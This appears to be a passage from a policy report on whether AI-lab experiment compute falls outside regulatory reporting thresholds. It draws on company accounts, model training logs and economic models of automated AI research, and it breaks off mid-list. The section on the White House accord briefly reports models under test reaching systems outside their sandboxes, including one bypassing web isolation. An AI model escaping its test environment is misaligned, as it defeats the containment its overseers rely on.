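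On the loose reading, a regulator would learn that a particular model can now do a substantial part of a company's AI research, which is information no other law provides. The report would often come before the model's release, since companies tend to use new models for their own research first. It would have to describe the capability, when the developer discovered it and any suspected implications for security, and the developer would have to send updates as it learned more. Evidence of the capability would trigger the report, but the bill doesn't require a running account of how the developer uses it. Nor does the bill require figures for experiments or computing, though the Secretary could add them to the contents of a report.

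The warning about perverse incentives applies here too, because a developer that never measures how much its agents speed up research has less evidence to report. To encourage honest reporting, the bill keeps the reports confidential and largely bars governments from using them to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. Agencies may still use them to respond to a threat to national security or public safety, but a regulator who learned of a very fast research loop would have few ways to act on the report.

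### Cluster reporting under Executive Order 14110

For a little over a year, federal policy was to track hardware as well as models. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden issued that October, directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. Developers also had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

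In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make this a regular system. Companies would notify it every quarter if they had a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second or a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or planned either within six months. The bureau would then send them questions.

A cluster threshold is well suited to tracking experiments because it applies whether the chips train one enormous model or a hundred thousand tiny ones. But the order's threshold was high. Reaching it takes about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, or around half that if the count uses the chip's faster 8-bit arithmetic. The company with 20,000 experiments a year needs only about 18,000 chips, so it would not have had to report its cluster. A larger company could also have spread its experiments over several data centres, each below the threshold, because small experiments, unlike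 a large training run, don't need fast links between sites.

The government could have calculated an upper limit on the use of a cluster that did qualify. At 35% utilisation, a cluster that can perform 10²⁰ FLOP per second delivers about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, more than five times what all 20,000 experiments need. The report wouldn't have shown whether the owner used this computation for experiments, one final training run or answering customers' questions. The bureau might have learned this from its follow-up questions, which could cover any current or planned activities related to developing the most powerful models. But officials would have had to think to ask about experiments, and only a company that had already crossed a threshold would have received the questions.

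President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the system got that far, and the proposed rule did not take effect. In a paper from the following month, Caputo (2025) explains that tracking large amounts of hardware had appealed to regulators because it showed which companies were scaling up pretraining and so, roughly, what their next models could do. Caputo argues that this link was already weakening as progress came to depend less on ever-larger pretraining runs. This makes a cluster report less useful for predicting one model's abilities. The report would be a more reliable measure of how much research a company could carry out, since experiments need chips whichever method they test.

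### The White House accord

The federal government's main current arrangement with the leading developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

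*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", and make sure the models don't hack or otherwise enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports.

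Neither account mentions experiments, research computing or the automation of AI research. An experiment is a kind of training, but the accord concerns frontier models, and a model trained with 10²² FLOP is hardly a frontier model. The accord fits the agent running the experiments better. It isn't clear that "deployment" includes a company's own use of a model, but the commitment on hacking would make little sense if it didn't. Mascellino links that commitment to several cases in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes a case from OpenAI in which a model bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. A research agent with access to a company's code and chips could cause the same kind of problem, so a company that takes the accord seriously should probably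 monitor its automated research loops for such behavior.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies agreed with the administration in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board review of compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

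A company could include research computing in its standards, for instance by limiting how many experiments an agent may start without approval, but the published terms don't call for this. If it did, the reports would go to its own board, and the published terms don't require it to send them to a regulator. The administration seems to exert pressure in other ways. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, says officials regularly prevent the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. But by the time a company asks to release a model, the experiments used to develop it are over, and the company may already be using that model to run the next ones.

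## What company accounts and development logs show about experiment spending

Most experiments fall outside the rules described so far, so it matters how much computing goes into them. Developers rarely publish that figure. The best evidence comes from company accounts and from the development logs of a few openly documented models. The accounts cover a whole company's spending in dollars, while each log covers the computing used on one project. Final training runs make up between a tenth and a quarter of spending on R&D compute in the accounts, but nearly two-thirds of the computing in the logs.

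### OpenAI in 2024

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, published a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending. It drew on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was only part of the research cost, because OpenAI spread that cost over "multiple years" in its books. Epoch assumed two years and so estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes research from training, so Epoch added the two together and got $5 billion of R&D compute.

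Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, assuming that a company pays for a model some months before the public sees it. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch knew more about that model's chips than about its FLOP, so it multiplied ranges for the number of H100s (40,000 to 100,000), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price per GPU-hour ($1.50 to $3). The middle of each range gives a cost of roughly $390 million. For the other models, Epoch estimated FLOP and converted them to dollars. GPT-4o, for example, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and even the higher figure would cost only about $80 million at 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

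The final runs together cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of R&D compute. Most of that was for GPT-4.5, so the estimate depends heavily on how many chips OpenAI used for that model and for how long. Even at the upper ends of all three GPT-4.5 ranges, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, and final runs would have taken only about a quarter of the total. The two-year assumption matters less. With no spreading, R&D compute would be $4 billion and the share of final runs 12%. With three years, it would be $6 billion and 8%.

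The investor documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year were projections. Audited accounts released since then fit the documents reasonably well. The journalist Ed Zitron reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI's research and development expense for 2024 was $7.81 billion. Companies normally include researchers' pay in that line, so $5 billion for computing would leave $2.8 billion for staff and everything else. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how the $5 billion was divided.

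### Two Chinese companies that went public

Data from one company in one year is limited evidence. In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these amounts with the estimated cost of training the models each company had released.

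They worked out the cost of each run with this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The cost of a run is its GPU-hours multiplied by the hourly price of a GPU. GPU-hours are the run's total FLOP divided by the FLOP one chip performs in an hour, which is its peak speed per second times utilisation times 3,600. The chip is normally an H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections, and its peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second. Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and fine-tuning. At $2 and 25%, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs about $2.2 million. The same run costs $1.2 million at $1.50 and 35%, and $5.6 million at $3 and 15%, so the assumed price and utilisation can change the estimate almost fivefold.

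Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. Each time, they used the same utilisation and price for all of a company's models, because they thought these depend mostly on the market and the period. This widens the final range, since errors for different models can't cancel out.

The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts. The study lists chip utilisation during reinforcement learning as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The middle of the appendix's range is about a third of the middle of the main text's, so using it would make the same amount of reinforcement learning cost about three times as much. The difference would matter a great deal for a model like Reflection AI's Beam, which needed more GPU-hours for reinforcement learning than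 for pretraining.

The study compared each year of spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, it compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models released in 2025. For Z.ai, it compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models released from October 2024 to September 2025. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, the study counted the base training only once.

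MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute over one year, 22.6% of it on final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute, 12.3% of it on final training runs. Denain and Wu describe the error bars as wide for both companies and for OpenAI.

Much of the uncertainty about MiniMax comes from one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu's middle estimate for its final run is $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, final runs fall to 12.2% of MiniMax's R&D compute (range 6.4% to 23.5%). That understates the share for the rest of the company, because the total still includes spending on Hailuo experiments. If the other models cost what the middle estimate suggests, the range for Hailuo 02 alone would put final runs anywhere from about 16% to 48% of the company's R&D compute. Final runs were therefore probably a minority of that compute, but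 the evidence is weaker than for OpenAI.

The published totals are also inconsistent. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu give a slightly lower figure for a twelve-month period that includes those nine months, so either the two figures are based on different definitions or one of them is wrong. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax spent more over the full year than Denain and Wu report, and final runs made up less than 22.6% of the total.

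Z.ai's disclosed amount covers only computing rented from other companies. Z.ai also owns some equipment, so its real total was higher. According to Epoch's breakdown, Z.ai spent $183 million in the first half of 2025, which would be 85% of the $216 million for the full twelve months. When spending grows that fast, much of the money probably goes to models released after the study's cut-off date. The study counts that spending but not those models' final runs, which makes the share of final runs look smaller.

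Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments. A follower can read the leaders' papers, train on the output of their models or learn that something is possible, so it should be able to spend more of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. With three companies, these results could easily be due to chance.

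### The rest of R&D compute

The remaining 77% to 90% of R&D compute is only an upper limit for experiments, because it also includes generating synthetic data, basic research and training models that the company never releases. It may also include internal inference, if a company records its researchers' use of coding agents as research. None of the accounts separates these uses.

Spending on computing other than final training runs is also an upper limit on spending outside the rules. The EU already counts the computing used to generate private synthetic data, and an unreleased model could be large enough to cross a threshold by itself. Even if regulators knew the exact cost of every final run, they couldn't tell from the accounts how much of the remaining spending went to computing they had already counted.

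The shares also measure money. Laws count FLOP, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer of them. Denain and Wu point out that chips used for research often sit idle between runs, or work on jobs that fail, while engineers put a lot of effort into keeping the hardware busy during a final run. If final runs take a share s of the spending, and other work achieves k times their utilisation at the same price per GPU-hour, then:

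Final runs' share of FLOP = s ÷ (s + k × (1 − s))

| Company | Share of spending | Share of FLOP if other work has half the utilisation | Share of FLOP if it has a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 18% | 30% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 22% | 36% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 37% | 54% |

Final runs at OpenAI would be in the majority only if other work were more than nine times less efficient than those runs. At MiniMax, other work would need to be only about three and a half times less efficient.

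But the correction can go the other way, because a final run that includes a lot of reinforcement learning may also have low utilisation. Prices can differ too, since the total is what a company paid, while Epoch priced the final runs at typical market rates. A company that paid more than those rates would appear to spend a smaller share of its budget on final runs than it really did.

Even with a large correction, the amount of compute is large relative to the legal thresholds. If OpenAI spent the remaining $4.5 billion at $2 per GPU-hour and achieved a utilisation of only 12.5%, it would have performed about 10²⁷ FLOP. That is ten times California's threshold, a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and five times the compute used by the 20,000 experiments in the earlier example.

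### What newer accounts add

Denain and Wu hoped that more companies would go public and disclose more. Anthropic filed to do so in October 2026, and its prospectus gives reliable totals, a big improvement on press reports, but doesn't show how much went to research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports one combined line of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion and compares it with revenue of $11.6 billion. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a market research firm, the line includes computing for purposes other than serving customers, which the comparison with revenue could obscure.

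Anthropic's third-quarter figure was $9.863 billion. Sacra reports that $5 billion of computing in that quarter was short-term capacity at higher prices, which makes it even harder to convert dollars into FLOP. Spending rose about 75% from the previous quarter, but the amount of computing Anthropic received probably rose by less.

In November 2026, Epoch AI published Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, which traces Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals also don't separate experiments from final runs, so they show how quickly the budget is growing but not whether spending on experiments is growing faster or slower than spending on final runs.

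Epoch's breakdown, which uses press reports, roughly divides Anthropic's 2025 compute spending into $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference. The prospectus provides a check on the $6.8 billion total. Sacra gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months, which would leave about $2.4 billion for the last quarter. That looks right, since Anthropic spent about $2 billion in the third quarter. The check doesn't cover the split between R&D and inference, and the $4.1 billion still combines experiments with final runs.

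OpenAI's audited accounts also don't show how much it spent on experiments. Zitron reports that the company's research and development expense rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. Zitron thinks the Microsoft payments were most likely for training models, but OpenAI recorded them as research and development, so they could equally include experiments and data generation. In 2026, OpenAI published data on how many experiments each researcher runs, but a count of runs doesn't show how large they are.

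The estimates for 2024 and 2025 remain the best available on final runs. Reinforcement learning has grown since then, which should raise the cost of final runs. Agents that can run experiments day and night should raise the cost of everything else. The accounts don't show which effect is larger.

### What the logs of open models count

A few developers publish enough about a model for readers to count the compute directly. The clearest case is SmolLM3, for which Hugging Face's playbook lists the H100-hours spent on the main training run and on the work around it.

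| Use | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining run | 276,480 | 63.2% |
| Tests for pretraining | 69,120 | 15.8% |
| Tests for midtraining | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 10.5% |

Hugging Face's tests took 115,200 GPU-hours, about a quarter of the total. Its usual test took about 290 GPU-hours, so a hundred would have needed only 29,000. Many tests must have been larger than that, or some chips must have sat idle between tests. Debugging and the restart after a trillion tokens took another tenth of the total.

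These figures also give a small check on the idea that experiments use chips inefficiently. SmolLM3 trained on about 11 trillion tokens, which comes to 2 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. This implies a utilisation of about 20% for the main run, compared with about 26% for the usual small test. The difference makes sense because eight chips in one machine spend less time waiting for each other than 384 chips spread over many machines. A small experiment can therefore be quite efficient while running, and the waste that Denain and Wu describe probably comes more from failed jobs and the time between runs.

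The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, measured the environmental impact of both developing and training its OLMo models. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) adds up the energy, water and carbon for a series of models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. It reports that development had about half the impact of the final training runs. If computing was roughly proportional to energy use, the final runs took about two-thirds of the total computing, a share similar to SmolLM3's.

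Energy use is only a rough guide to compute. Morrison and colleagues found that power use during training varied between about 15% and 85% of the hardware's maximum, because chips draw much less power while they wait. An experiment that leaves its chips idle half the time will therefore look smaller in an energy log than in a count of GPU-hours. But the two logs agree well enough that this probably doesn't matter much here.

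The best-known company figure for the cost of a model comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek put training at 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 per hour. The report states that this covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and tests of architectures, algorithms and data, but many people took it to be the cost of developing the model.

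The cost of those tests is unknown. If official training accounted for the same share of the total as SmolLM3's main run, the total would be about $9 million. If it accounted for the same share as OpenAI's final runs in 2024, the total would be $58 million. The published figure could therefore understate the cost of building such a model by a factor of ten.

The makeup of the final run can also change quickly. DeepSeek's post-training took only about 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%, whereas Beam's reinforcement learning took twice as many GPU-hours as its pretraining. Two developers with identical experiments could therefore report very different shares of compute spent on them just because one did far more reinforcement learning at the end.

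### Why the logs and the accounts disagree

Company accounts and project logs differ mainly because the accounts cover more work. A project log starts when a team decides to build a particular model and leaves out most of what the team already knew. Hugging Face built SmolLM3 with datasets and methods it had tested in earlier projects, but the table doesn't include that testing or the GPU-hours spent generating synthetic data. A company's accounts include all of this, along with research that led nowhere, abandoned models and early work on models that will come out next year.

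Open developers can also rely more on published recipes, and they often want a good small model more than a new method. This probably explains part of the gap between SmolLM3 and OpenAI. It explains less about MiniMax and Z.ai, which could also learn from the leaders but still spent most of their money on other things.

Errors in timing are too small to account for the difference. You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year, or grows about 32% per quarter. If OpenAI's models came out two quarters after it paid for them, and Epoch allowed for only one, the correct share for final runs would be about 13% instead of 9.6%. Utilisation could account for more, but even if OpenAI's other work had a quarter of the utilisation of final runs, the share would rise only to 30%.

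Company accounts are a better guide for regulators than development logs because the laws target large companies with many research teams, and a log of one modest project leaves out most of what such a company does. The logs still show that tests alone, not counting synthetic data or abandoned models, can use a quarter of a project's computing even when the team knows roughly what it wants to build. A frontier company looking for new methods probably devotes a larger share of its computing to tests. Measuring that share would require the company to report its computing in standard categories, as some researchers have proposed.

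MiniMax's spending illustrates what model thresholds can miss. At $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilisation, its final runs for 2025 add up to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP across all its models. Hailuo 02 took about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the middle estimate, so it is quite possible that no single model reached the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company spent $109 million on other R&D compute. Even at half the utilisation, this would have bought about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the threshold. Some of that compute may count towards a model's total because it generated private synthetic data, but the company's accounts don't show how much.

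## How much small experiments contribute to AI progress: past innovations and economic models

Companies can spend most of their R&D compute on work that doesn't count towards any model threshold. This matters little if small experiments bring only minor improvements, but a lot if they can produce something like the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, or if AI agents can speed up progress just by running more of them. Researchers have studied these possibilities using past innovations and economic models of how research turns labour and computing into better algorithms.

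### What past innovations cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. The innovations came from two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and three of their predecessors, so each had already proved useful in a large final training run. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP for every model trained in the paper that introduced it, including tests. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some innovations need many chips but only briefly.

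The models in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Each of the 20,000 experiments in the earlier example uses 250 times as much. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among many chips, took almost no FLOP, but its developers needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations were like this. Many of them do the same mathematics more efficiently, so engineers could check that they worked without training a whole model.

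Barnett then estimated that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed to use more compute on an innovation than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That was on the order of 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100s.

These totals cover only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier work that each paper built on and later tests at larger scale, so the innovations took more computing than the totals show. Innovations that companies kept secret are missing too. But researchers who faced a cap would have been more careful with their computing, and some of the excluded half might have fit under it. The count also gives every innovation equal weight, though losing the Transformer would have mattered more than losing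 a slightly better way to normalise numbers inside a network.

The compute used to develop new innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation, excluding those that need almost no compute, will use 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments whether or not they need to, so this growth doesn't prove that new ideas require larger experiments.

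### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out how much individual innovations contributed, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed recent improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same error (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

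Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together they saved a factor of 7.9, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of network. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for things the team did not test, such as better data, raise the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times too small.

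The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, none above 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower error, which takes more computing. Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for training a notable model in 2023, the trend implies that the switch to an early Transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computing between model size and data, cut it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by about 2.6, for a total reduction of roughly 3,400 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, and both help more as training runs grow.

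Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the headline figure is an extrapolation five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Epoch AI also thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than gains that depend on scale do.

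If the gains do depend on scale, a company can't keep improving its models indefinitely through experiments alone. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is a model's capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 10,000 adds nothing, because the training run is too small to benefit. Thousands of small experiments might find excellent algorithms that the company can't benefit from until it gets more chips.

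Reality is probably less extreme. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. That is a tenfold gain in five years, compared with about 180-fold at the rate behind the 22,000-fold estimate.

### Can small experiments find the large gains?

An innovation can help large models most and still have a detectable benefit in a small test. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the scale at which an innovation helps most with the scale at which its benefit can be detected.

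Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, concluded that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. His team reviewed published research and ran tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale together made training about 3.5 times as efficient, compared with published estimates of 10 to 50 times for the Transformer at large scale. On this view, a researcher with few chips could test an idea that works at large scale, see no benefit and drop it.

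Critics replied that the three largest advances Josephson discussed all came from tiny experiments. These were the Transformer, mixture-of-experts (using only some of a model's parameters for each token, as Beam does) and multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. The papers that introduced them trained their main models with around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is about six hours on one H100 and one ten-millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

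The historical record supports the critics on this point. Barnett's 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the Transformer paper includes every model in the paper, so it fits the critics' figure well. Josephson's own experiments add little, because his team tested only one of the supposedly compute-dependent advances, multi-query attention. The team measured its effect on training, but its purpose is to save memory when the model runs, and engineers can calculate that saving for a large model with simple arithmetic.

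Gundlach's experiments offer some support for each side. The Transformer's growing advantage was already visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so a researcher who repeats a small test at several sizes, as Reflection AI did with its ladder, can spot some gains that grow with scale. But the Chinchilla rule replaced an earlier rule derived partly from models that were too small. The old rule worked about as well as the new one at the sizes researchers had tested, but it got steadily worse at larger sizes, so following it wasted computing on every large run.

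Three famous successes are also a biased sample. A very large improvement is easy to notice, so researchers probably find it earlier and at a smaller scale than a typical one. Larger tests probably contributed a lot to the versions of these designs in today's models. Outsiders know very little about how well the companies' unpublished innovations carry over to larger scales. Small experiments seem able to find even the most important advances, but nobody has shown how often they do, or how far a company could get with small experiments alone.

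### A model with two inputs

History is a poor guide to what happens when a company suddenly has a hundred times as much research labour and the same number of chips. Economists therefore use a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research labour L, which can be human or AI, with experiment compute K:

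F = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective research effort, γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the important number, is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that wants the same research effort as cheaply as possible will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and clever researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra researchers soon have too few chips to test their ideas.

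Set K, L and F to 1 today and give the inputs equal weight. Now let labour grow a hundredfold while compute stays fixed.

With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98.

With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² = 30.25.

The same agents on the same chips increase research effort about twofold when σ = 0.5 and about thirtyfold in the other case. When σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort.

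Research effort then improves the algorithms, whose quality is A:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F^λ

The constant θ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and φ determines whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better. Once AI does the research, better algorithms also let the same chips run more agents, so L grows with A. Whitfill and Wu call it an "intelligence explosion" if this loop makes A grow explosively.

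If σ is above 1, the loop explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps F, and an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. In that case, an unchanged team of human researchers would also eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So in their model, a software-only explosion depends mostly on σ.

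### How late the limit might come

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses the same formula to argue that a ceiling on the speed of progress may be so high that it hardly matters at first. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy would put the maximum speed of AI software progress between about 2 and 100 times today's. One study of American manufacturing, for example, found an elasticity of about 0.7, which implies a maximum of about six times today's speed.

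Davidson doubts that studies of factories are a good guide to automated research. They typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, and automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the hopeless ones early. Tests of this ability in AI agents have since begun. Davidson thinks that a maximum below ten times today's speed is implausible and that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

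The table applies the formula to several elasticities, with compute fixed and equal weights. Today's output is 1.

| Elasticity σ | Labour × 100 | Labour × 100,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 25,000 | none |

Across Davidson's preferred range, 100 times the labour speeds up research six to ten times, so whether the speed-up has a ceiling makes little difference at that stage. It matters much more with 100,000 times the labour, when the speed-up ranges from 20 to 316 times. Compute would therefore become a constraint only after progress had already sped up a lot. Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that software could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

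A commenter on Davidson's essay said that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, the commenter argued, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, which they clearly aren't. Davidson agreed that this makes a low elasticity of substitution between them less likely.

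But the formula may have the wrong input. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a company can run more of them on the same chips. The objection is that a company learns mainly from experiments close in size to its largest training run. Whitfill and Wu write the number of these as:

E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

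Here x is how far researchers can extrapolate. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't raise E, because the company also uses them to improve its largest model, and the experiments have to keep pace with that model. Even if all of the estimated $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside final runs in 2024 had gone to experiments, it would have paid for only 11 or 12 the size of GPT-4.5's final run, or about 1,150 at one hundredth of that size.

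This also weakens the argument from history, since E has not grown by anything like eight orders of magnitude. Davidson replies that E has probably fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, but progress didn't slow down. Gundlach's results complicate this reply. If much of the measured progress came from using old ideas in larger runs, the rate of progress could have stayed steady while the discovery of new ideas slowed. An individual company may also have kept up its number of large experiments by buying more chips, and Davidson isn't confident about that part of the history.

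### Estimates from companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, they compared changes in the ratio of compute to staff with changes in wages relative to computing prices. They estimated σ at 2.58 when the input was raw compute, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes, but at −0.10 when the input was near-frontier experiments. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

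The same history supports both results. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as it would if they could replace researchers with computing. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured this way, companies spent a growing share on experiments even though these were becoming more expensive relative to researchers, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

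The data can't show which version is right. Many of the wage figures came from job postings and similar sources, and the staff counts include people who do no research. The weakest figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at one third of training compute for every company and year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would not change, because the ratio drops out of the comparison. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The estimate for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because the method treats the number of those experiments as practically constant.

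*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the returns to research, r. If doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1, and if efficiency quadruples, r is 2. With effort measured by published papers, the central estimates for three fields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9, with very wide ranges. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that returns like these would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half after AI R&D is fully automated, if nothing else got in the way.

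That calculation leaves out compute. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing takes up about two-thirds of research spending. With σ = 1, labour then accounts for only a third of the effect, so they divide r by three. The central estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the loop fizzles out. However, Epoch AI thinks the usual estimate of software progress, about threefold a year, is too low, and its best guess is tenfold. That would roughly double r. For language models, which had the highest estimate, r would then be about 1.3 after dividing by three. So whether the loop fizzles out can depend on the assumed rate of progress, even with σ fixed at 1.

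Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production function. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1
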